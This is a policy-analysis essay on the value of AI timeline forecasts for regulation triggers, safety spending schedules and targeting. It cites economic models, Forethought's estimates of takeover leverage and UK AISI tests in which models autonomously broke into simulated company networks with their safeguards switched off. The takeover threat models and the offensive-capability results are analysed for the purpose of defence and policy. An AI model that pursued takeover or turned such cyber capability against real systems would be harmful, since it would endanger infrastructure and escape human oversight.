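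The government may have little time to recognize a warning sign. If the first clear sign appears nine months before the harm and prepared rules need four months to take effect, the government has five months to notice the sign, agree on what it means and decide. Agreeing in advance on a trigger, which links a measurable event to a particular response, leaves much less to argue about in those five months. It would also help the slow-moving policymaker described earlier, who acts only well above the threshold.

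But people can still argue about whether the event has happened, as Anthropic and METR did over the early-warning threshold for automated research. A trigger is more useful if the government also decides in advance who will do the measuring, what access they will have and what happens if the result is unclear.

A rule triggered by actual danger may take effect too late. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In his scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Pausing development at the start greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, but pausing after about month 16 increases it, because the existing model is already dangerous to operate and new safety research can reduce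 only the little danger still ahead. A government using this scenario would need a trigger based on an early capability, such as automated programming, even though the danger would still be low.

### Irreversible choices and the prospect of learning

In the 1970s, environmental economists studied the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible development. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Nobody knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. If the landowner waits and learns that it does, keeping the forest yields 320. If it doesn't, converting it yields 140, whereas a permanent commitment to preserve it would have yielded only 60.

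The OECD defines the value of waiting as the expected result of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment. Calculated the same way, the option value of preparation in the AI example is 20 − 13 = 7. Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value* that the option value of delaying an all-or-nothing development can't exceed the value of information in the same decision. The example is consistent with this result, since 7 is less than the 14 that perfect information was worth when the government had to choose between rules and waiting.

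Option value isn't always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. AI policymakers could make the mistake of studying a rule's timing in detail while relying on a rough guess about the harm it would prevent.

With AI, as with climate change, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. A country that delays cutting emissions may be unable to undo the resulting warming, but if it cuts them now, it may never recover the money it spends. Likewise, a developer can't recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download, and a government can't restore the years of life that patients lost because a rule delayed a useful medicine. Advocates on both sides can therefore claim that their policy keeps options open.

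In the running example, the prospect of learning can push policy either way. If the government expects to recognise the fast world when it begins, then at a prior of 0.3 it prepares today instead of imposing rules, which is less strict. At a prior of 0.1, it prepares instead of just waiting, which is more cautious.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition under which expecting better information later should reduce a risky activity now. The condition is hard to apply when harm accumulates with use, so Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out a version of that case. In their model, society consumes a possibly toxic product in two periods. The damage depends on total consumption, and scientists learn more about the toxicity between the periods.

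Better science has two opposite effects in this model. Society can adjust its consumption later, so it has less reason to make sacrifices before it knows whether they are necessary. But future consumption will also depend more on what scientists discover, which makes the future riskier and gives a cautious society a reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues find that better science justifies more prevention now only if

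−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

Here v is the utility of consumption and each prime marks a derivative. The left side, called prudence, measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier. The fraction on the right is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike risk. In the standard case where relative risk aversion is a constant γ, the condition simplifies to γ < 1. Economists often use values of 1 or higher, and above 1 the prospect of better science is a reason for less prevention now.

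Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle whether to act now or wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. That case holds whenever information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility. A government can check this for its own policies by asking whether it would change course after good or bad news. A pause that was politically impossible to lift, for example, would make later good news much less useful.

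### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that a government expecting rapid AI progress should sometimes want people to adopt AI later, even though they have more to gain from it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the damage in each sector using the new technology is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will happen, regardless of how much it uses the technology.

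The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up later. If the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, faster improvement in the technology usually calls for slower adoption, because it increases the damage in sectors that can't switch back. Faster improvement also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it.

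In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman put the probability of an eventual disaster at 20 percent, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Learning is slow under these assumptions. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen only to about 8 percent.

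The result has limits. Faster growth can justify more adoption in the early years, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The result may also reverse in sectors where the technology would still be worth using after a disaster. The model also requires the growth rate to stay below the rate at which society discounts future benefits (4 percent in the illustration), so it can't describe a faster economic boom.

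*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies for a different reason. If a company's AI system would benefit little from later advances, faster progress can make it less attractive to deploy the system fully now but more attractive to run a small pilot. Tewari works at a venture capital firm and models private profits, so the paper offers only limited guidance to governments.

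### Learning from use

Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption about AI. Gans considers what happens if regulators learn about harms only when people use the technology. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

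In Gans's model, wider use of AI in the first period makes regulators more likely to detect any harm before the second. Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period and, with a probability of 0.3, damage of 4. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can continue only if it is safe. If results in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first, they add 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. The total is 0.43, so adoption is worthwhile even though the government expects a loss in the first period.

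This works only if the government can stop using AI after discovering the harm. The next table shows how the opportunity to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimistic government is one that, given what it already knows, expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

| How regulators learn | If the government can reverse adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| From people using AI | Faster adoption | Slower if the government is optimistic, possibly faster if it is pessimistic |
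| From laboratory tests and the passage of time | No change | Slower if the government is optimistic, no change if it is pessimistic |

Gans focuses mainly on familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. For these harms, a government may learn a lot from early use and still have time to respond. The argument is much weaker for the harm in the running example, which causes a loss of 100 if the country is unprepared and may leave no second period in which to apply what was learned.

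Another possible reason that preparation reduced the value of the forecast is that it left less damage for regulators to avoid by learning. In the model, when regulators learn from use and can reverse it, better ways of limiting the damage reduce the benefit of learning.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Regulators can learn about a technology both from its use and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning when a company decides how far to scale up a technology over time. Scaling up can't be undone, and waiting postpones the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to go ahead, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or captures an unusually large share of the gains.

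They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns more. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the company and had only its own information. The company can then scale up to the cap or stop below it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however strong its bias within the model's assumptions. The cap stops an overeager company from going further than the regulator would. If such a company chooses to stay below the cap, it has a good reason to keep its options open, which also benefits the regulator.

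Their second theorem shows that, if the technology can have only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This supports pre-agreed triggers, which companies may otherwise expect the government to abandon under pressure. But the theorem covers only the regulator's own interests, and a new government might have different ones.

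The guarantee is also for the worst case, so a regulator with reliable information about the company could do better on average with another policy. The model provides no numbers for AI, so to set the cap, a regulator would still need to estimate how quickly it could learn more and how dangerous each level of capability might be.

### How productive is safety research?

Slowing AI down is more useful if researchers can use the extra time to make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if the technology can become safe over time, provided harms don't get easier to fix as it scales up. In Li Gan's model, the main unknown is how fast safety improves.

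In this model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of a catastrophe stays below a ceiling and that no advance in capability arrives more than 12 months late. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from overtaking the laboratory.

Without safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's reference productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if all computing power goes to safety. That adds up to at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, the 18 that development would normally take plus the 12-month delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 57 percent of the reference level, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the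 deadline.

Li Gan also finds a policy that keeps them if productivity is at least 69 percent of the reference level. The laboratory first spends up to a year on safety research alone, then follows its original AI development schedule, shifted by the length of the delay. Because computing power quadruples each year, development after a 12-month delay takes 12.5 percent of the laboratory's computing power instead of 50 percent, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the reference level, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

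The cost to customers depends on the lowest productivity the regulator must allow for. The table compares a case where the regulator can rule out productivity below 69 percent of the reference level with one where it can rule out productivity below the reference level itself.

| | Regulator can rule out productivity below 69% | Regulator can rule out productivity below 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on safety research alone | 12 months | 7.5 months |
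| Share of computing power for customers during later development | None | 38.9% |
| Value of services lost over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Value of services lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if true productivity is at the reference level | 2% | 8% |

Better evidence about safety research thus reduces the five-year loss from 13 to 4.1 percent. This difference of 8.9 percentage points isn't the value of the information as defined earlier, because the cheaper policy leaves more risk and Gan doesn't convert that risk into money. A study might also find that productivity is lower than the regulator had hoped. To value such a study, the regulator would need to know how likely each result was and how much it would pay to avoid a catastrophe.

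Most of the saving comes from giving customers some computing power during later development. With a full year of safety research, better evidence would reduce the loss to 5 percent. Shortening the safety research to 7.5 months would save only another 0.9 percentage points.

The numbers rest on probabilities from the AI Futures Project, which Li Gan describes as judgements, not estimates. The project put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors enforce a limit on risk. Gan treats that limit as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the probability that much. He finds that a month of research at the usual scale must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, and he uses this rate as his reference level, though nobody has measured it directly.

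The required productivity would stay the same if the initial probability of catastrophe were much lower and the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. But the policy of doing safety research first works well only if methods developed on early models still protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, the policy would need productivity above the reference level. The work is a single-author preprint. The author used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked the output.

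### What forecasters should study

These models don't all need the same information, and most of them have little use for a more precise date.

| Model | Would a better forecast of dates change the policy? | Other useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Running example with preparation | Yes, if it moves the probability of the fast world below 0.06 or above 0.53 | How reliably the government would recognise the fast world |
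| Acemoglu and Lensman | Not directly, but a forecast of the technology's growth rate could | The probability and size of a disaster, and how many sectors could switch back |
| Gans | No | Whether AI is harmful, and whether regulators can learn this without widespread use |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | How dangerous the technology is at each scale |
| Li Gan | Not the date when the period begins, but its length and the lead over a rival matter | How productive safety research is, and whether its results still work on later models |

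In Li Gan's model, it makes no difference whether AI automates software engineering in 2027 or 2035, because the model measures time from that event. The time between that event and the arrival of the most capable systems matters a great deal. If that period were 36 months instead of 18 and nothing else changed, the regulator would have 48 months to keep its promises, and the minimum productivity would fall from 57 to 36 percent of the reference level.

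None of the four published models includes the time it takes to put a law in place. Regulators in these models can act as soon as they decide to, but a real government must first draft rules and hire testers. If that takes two years and the first clear sign of danger comes nine months before the harm, preparation has to begin before that sign appears. The government can then use a forecast of dates to judge how long it can safely put off preparing.

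Suppose starting a year later would save 0.5 in staff and upkeep but leave the country unprepared for one more year. If the capability arrived during that extra year, the harm would be 100 instead of the 34 that a prepared government loses. The delay is worthwhile only if the probability of arrival in that year is below about 0.8 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI roughly a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039, or about 1.5 percent a year on average. If AGI were the dangerous capability, even the panel's late dates could justify starting now, unless forecasters could show that the probability was much lower in the first few years.

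## Timing of spending: the direct estimates for AI timelines

Governments also have to decide when to spend money on AI safety. If human-level AI is five years away, money saved for the 2040s will probably come too late. If it is thirty years away, spending now gives up investment returns, and much of the research it pays for will be out of date before anyone needs it. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) gives one of the few direct estimates of how much accurate timelines help with this choice.

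### The spending model

The estimate extends a model of charitable giving from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). In the model, a single funder controls all the money the effective altruism movement has set aside for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder can pay for safety research or for influence over the companies developing AI. Unspent money grows by 20 percent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 percent, partly because new donors join.

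Spending has steeply diminishing returns in this model. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence loses half its strength in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. In the medium-difficulty case, that chance would be 10 percent if AGI arrived immediately.

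The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline, Q(t) is the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year, so utility is a discounted probability of success. The discount accounts for other disasters or developments that would make the funder's work irrelevant. At this rate, a success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as one in 2022.

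The best spending schedule depends heavily on the timeline. If making AI safe is of medium difficulty, a funder whose median date for AGI is 2030 should spend about 30 percent of its money each year until then, while one with a median of 2040 should spend about 12 percent. If it is hard, the figures are 35 and 8 percent. In an earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors could change their spending only once a decade, which is too coarse for comparing dates a few years apart.

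### The gain from a change of mind

Cook compared two timelines. The short one had a median of 2027, with the middle half of its probability between 2025 and 2030. The medium one came from Metaculus and had a median of 2039, with the middle half between 2030 and 2060. Cook found the best spending schedule for each timeline, then calculated how well each schedule would do under both timelines.

Cook repeated the exercise with an alternate model, in which a community builds up capacity such as skills, people and trust. The community can keep investing in that capacity or use it up on work that reduces risk immediately but soon loses its value.

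| Model | Correct timeline | Utility with the other timeline's schedule | Utility with the right schedule | Gain reported by Cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Main | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Alternate | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Alternate | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

The summary at the top of Cook's post swaps the main model's two gains, giving 40 percent for switching to the short timeline and 20 percent for switching to the medium one. The figures in the body are more reliable, because they follow from the four utilities and agree with Cook's conclusion that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain. Someone who wrongly expects AGI soon spends money that could have grown for years.

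The gains are largest when making AI safe is hard and smallest when it is easy, probably because even a poor schedule can succeed when the problem is easy. If the probability a funder gives the short timeline changes by less than 10 percentage points, the new schedule is hardly better than the old one. Even a change from 40 to 60 percent gains very little. As with the adjustable rules discussed earlier, a schedule close to the best one is nearly as good.

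### The value before the answer is known

These percentages measure how much a funder gains after changing its mind. The value of information also depends on how likely the funder is to change its mind. Cook doesn't calculate that value, but simple arithmetic with the main model's four utilities gives an upper limit on it.

Suppose the funder thinks the two timelines are equally likely. The medium schedule then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.178 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.175, and the short schedule has 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.127 = 0.170. If the funder could learn which timeline was right, it would use the matching schedule and expect 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.1925. That is 0.0175, or 10 percent, more than the medium schedule. The true value of this information can't be higher and may well be lower, because the funder could choose a compromise schedule that does better than 0.175 without learning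 anything new.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to other starting beliefs.

| Credence in the short timeline | Better of the two schedules | Expected utility without the answer | Expected utility with it | Most the answer can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Medium | 0.1723 | 0.1741 | 1% |
| 25% | Medium | 0.1735 | 0.1823 | 5% |
| 50% | Medium | 0.1750 | 0.1925 | 10% |
| 75% | Short | 0.1915 | 0.2028 | 6% |
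| 95% | Short | 0.2087 | 0.2110 | 1% |

The limit peaks at about 11 percent, when credence in the short timeline is 56 percent and the two schedules are equally good. A funder who is 95 percent sure of the short timeline would gain 35 percent by learning that it was wrong, but sees only a 5 percent chance of that, so the expected gain from learning which timeline is correct is about 1 percent. In the alternate model, the limit is 6 percent at 50 percent credence and never exceeds 12 percent, even though one change of mind can bring a gain of 45 percent.

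A utility gain of at most 10 percent can still be worth a lot of money. Cook and Corlouer found that starting with 10 percent more money would raise utility by 4.7 percent, and starting with 50 percent more would raise it by about 22 percent. A 10 percent gain is therefore equivalent to adding a little over a fifth to the $4 billion, or roughly $0.9 billion. This conversion is rough because they calculated the effect of extra money in a case where success was more likely than in Cook's comparison.

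The funder could gain at least as much without a forecast. At medium difficulty and with a median of 2040, Cook and Corlouer's best schedule was about 15 percent better than spending a constant 4 percent a year, and they thought the movement was spending less than 4 percent. Cook also noted that the movement was spending less than even the medium timeline justified. Spending more was right under either timeline, so a better forecast would have changed only the size of the increase.

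The 10 percent limit applies to learning which of two broad distributions is right, and learning the actual date would be worth more. Cook and Corlouer model something close to this, a "fire alarm" that reveals when AGI will arrive shortly before it does. If the alarm comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10 percent of its money in that time, utility is 36 percent higher than with no alarm. With a year's notice and 20 percent of the money, it is 56 percent higher. The alarm in the model is never false, and part of the gain comes from assuming that the funder can spend money usefully in a hurry. Still, the result somewhat supports paying for monitoring and a plan for using its warnings before paying for better long-range forecasts.

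All of these figures depend on guesses. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. Cook expected accurate timelines to be worth less in that version of the model.

### What has changed since 2022

The median of the short timeline was about five years away when Cook wrote, but only a year away by the end of 2026. A funder who became convinced of the short timeline now would have little time to act, and would find it hard to compensate by spending faster because the model assumes diminishing returns. Switching to the spending schedule for the short timeline would therefore probably gain less than 20 percent.

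The dollar amounts are also out of date. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed before Cook's post appeared. Much more funding may have become available since. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit that funds safety projects, predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety.

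Anyone rerunning the model would need new timelines. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He contrasted this with Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The two distributions overlap a great deal. Kokotajlo's 80 percent range ran from 2027 to after 2050, and Ord's ran from 3 to 100 years away.

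Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to be confident in a short or a long timeline. If he is right, few funders should start from the near-certainty that produces Cook's largest gains. Most should start out unsure between the two, where knowing which timeline is right would be worth more, but a modest shift in belief changes the best spending schedule very little.

### From a private funder to a finance ministry

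A finance ministry faces a similar choice but would have to change many of the inputs. It has no endowment growing at 20 percent a year, and many governments can borrow at a few percent, so spending early costs them much less in lost growth. Cook attributes the alternate model's larger gains partly to its higher returns on saving. By the same reasoning, accurate timelines are probably worth less to a ministry than to a foundation, at least for deciding when to spend.

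A ministry that spends too early would still pay for research that goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer guess that only 1 to 30 percent of research on 2022 language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. But a ministry that waits may find it harder than a foundation to catch up, because it needs a legislature to approve its budget and must find trained people to hire.

The private funder in the model divides its spending roughly equally between research and influence over AI companies. A government can pass laws, so it has less need to buy influence. It may also be able to delay AGI, whereas the funder's spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives in the model. The model leaves out every other use of money, but a finance ministry has to compare AI safety with hospitals and schools.

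Much public spending goes on projects that take years to produce anything, such as a new research institute. Ord discounts such projects by the chance that transformative AI arrives before they pay off. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to pay off keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If a new forecast doubled that chance, the project would keep 60 percent, a reduction of a quarter. Switching to a quicker project would make sense only if it was already worth at least three-quarters as much as the slower one. Ord thinks the best option is often several times better than the next, in which case the forecast wouldn't change the decision.

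He recommends that governments do more to hedge against AI arriving early. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he said they should also build institutions and treaties that may take many years.

### How much action achieves on each timeline

A policymaker who plans around the most likely timeline may spend money where it does little good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, distinguishes the probability of a timeline from its leverage, which is how much someone's actions would achieve if that timeline were correct. The policymaker should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by its leverage.

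Taylor and MacAskill consider three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They measure leverage by how much an action improves the expected value of the future. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, another version of the note, gives the formula, which applies separately to each timeline:

Gain = (Pₓ − P_b) · K_b + Pₓ · (Kₓ − K_b)

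P is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and K is the value of the future if the world avoids one. The subscript b marks a baseline, such as doing nothing, and x marks the best available action. The first term is the benefit of making a takeover less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving the future if the world avoids one.

People often argue that short timelines have more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of a takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. It estimated the value of a future without a takeover separately, on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

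| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both estimate that avoiding a takeover is worth the most in 2035, about 30 to 50 percent more than in 2027. They think a very early date makes it more likely that a few people will seize power, and that a late one gives China and other authoritarian governments more influence. Someone working to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage on the short timeline only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50 percent more there.

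Forethought thinks well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more. A finance ministry might therefore assign its experienced officials to plan for AI arriving early, but design most of its budget for the mid-2030s.

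The estimates are weak evidence. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the short timeline first. Their estimates of the value of the future also differ by a factor of three to five in every scenario. A ministry that doesn't share their views about the distant future can still use the method by measuring leverage as the losses its own spending would prevent.

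Suppose a ministry can spend a fixed sum on an emergency programme or a research institute. The programme helps only in the fast world. The institute helps only in the slow world, where it prevents $10 billion in losses. The probability of the fast world is 0.3, and the available forecast is right 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. The figures are again invented.

If the emergency programme would also prevent losses of 10, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the institute's is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the ministry should fund the institute. With perfect information, the ministry would always prevent losses of 10, so that information is worth 10 − 7 = 3. The table shows how these results change with the emergency programme's leverage if the probabilities stay the same.

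| Losses the emergency programme prevents in the fast world | Probability of the fast world above which it is the better choice | Best choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Institute | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | Institute | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Institute | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.33 | Institute | 6 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 0.2 | Emergency programme | 7 | 3.2 |

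Even a perfect forecast is worthless if the emergency programme achieves nothing, because the ministry then has no useful way to respond to fast progress. If the programme prevents losses of 40, the ministry should fund it even though slow progress is more than twice as likely as fast progress.

The ministry may not know how much the programme would achieve. Suppose it could prevent losses of either 5 or 35, with equal chances. The average is 20, so without further information the ministry should still fund the institute. If the ministry learned that the figure was 35, the programme's expected benefit would rise to 10.5, making it the better choice. Learning in advance which figure is right is therefore worth 0.5 × (10.5 − 7) = 1.75, about half as much as the 80 percent forecast. The ministry might be able to find out by running a trial of the programme.

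## Targeting: which harms, sectors and actors come first

A government may be able to predict which effects of advanced AI will come first even if it can't predict when advanced AI will arrive. The order of those effects can change whom a policy should help, with the same budget and starting date.

Suppose a ministry has one budget, which it can spend on defending against cyberattacks that use AI or on helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. The two problems are equally likely to come first, and the ministry must commit the money before it knows which will. In this example, which again uses invented figures, spending on the problem that comes first averts $60 billion of harm, and spending on the other averts $10 billion.

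If the ministry spends everything on one problem, it averts 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 units of harm on average. If it knew which problem would come first, it would avert 60. The value of knowing depends on how much harm the ministry could avert by splitting the money. If returns are constant, an even split also averts 35, so perfect information is worth 25. If the first money spent on each problem does the most good, an even split might avert 45, and perfect information is worth only 15. A split could also avert less than spending everything on one problem, because each programme may need a minimum size to work.

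| | Constant returns | First money does most good | Each programme needs a minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted by an even split | 35 | 45 | 25 |
| Best plan without a forecast | Any split | Even split | Everything on one problem |
| Value of perfect information | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Value of a forecast that is right 80% of the time | 15 | 5.6 | 15 |
| Value of a forecast that is right 60% of the time | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |

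The last two rows of the middle column assume that the harm averted is 10 + 90x − 40x², where x is the share of the budget spent on the problem that comes first. With the 60 percent forecast, this ministry should move only an eighth of its budget towards the predicted problem. If it moved its whole budget, it would avert 40, which is 5 less than if it ignored the forecast.

Information about targets is therefore worth most when dividing spending among them does little good. It is worth less when one option is already clearly better than the others. For example, with constant returns and an 80 percent chance that cyberattacks come first, perfect information would add only 10.

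Knowing the order would be worth the same whether the first problem arrived in 2027 or 2037, but the time between the two problems matters. If the second comes five years after the first, the ministry can deal with it in a later budget, and a wrong first guess costs much less.

### Cyber capability

Britain has unusually good data on the first of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates their 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and the government gave the figure in a December press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted,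 according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The revision is large for anyone planning a defence budget. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight-hour tasks from there takes almost five doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks in AISI's set that would take an expert eight hours or more. The size of the jump is uncertain because six tasks are a small sample and AISI has timed few experts on them.

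AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the first results. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The Romanian news article *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts.

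The tests provide less evidence about which organisations attackers will reach first. Their main limits, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), are that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. But AISI thinks its results understate what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

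Much of the right response doesn't depend on a forecast. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor, and keep tested backups. Its deputy chief technology officer acknowledged that none of this advice is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Publishing advice to everyone costs little more than publishing it to a few.

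Security specialists and money for new equipment are much harder to spread. A team that spends one day at each of twenty hospitals may leave none of them secure. To decide where to send the team, the government needs to know which attackers will get the new capabilities first.

Hostile states may be the first actors to focus on. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. Energy companies would then be a priority, because many of their older systems were never meant to be connected to the internet.

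Alternatively, criminals may gain strong cyber capabilities first by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. They can also be very cheap. A full run at one simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Criminals who can attack this cheaply have less reason to be selective, so small firms and local councils would need help sooner.

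GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could have similar capabilities between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps, so a better forecast would help here.

If the forecast confirmed a date in early 2027, the government should send its specialists to weakly defended organisations to isolate systems and test backups, because there would be no time to replace anything. If it pointed to 2028, the government could assign more of its specialists to replacing control systems in energy and water. The forecast would have to arrive within weeks to be useful in the first case.

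Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A ministry deciding at the end of 2026 whether to prioritise cyber defence or help for displaced workers should therefore probably treat cyber harms as more likely than not to come first. Much of the remaining value of better forecasts would come from predicting who will attack whom.

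### Employment

The evidence on jobs is much less settled. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford reported from US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. That October, the Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole US labour market and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release.

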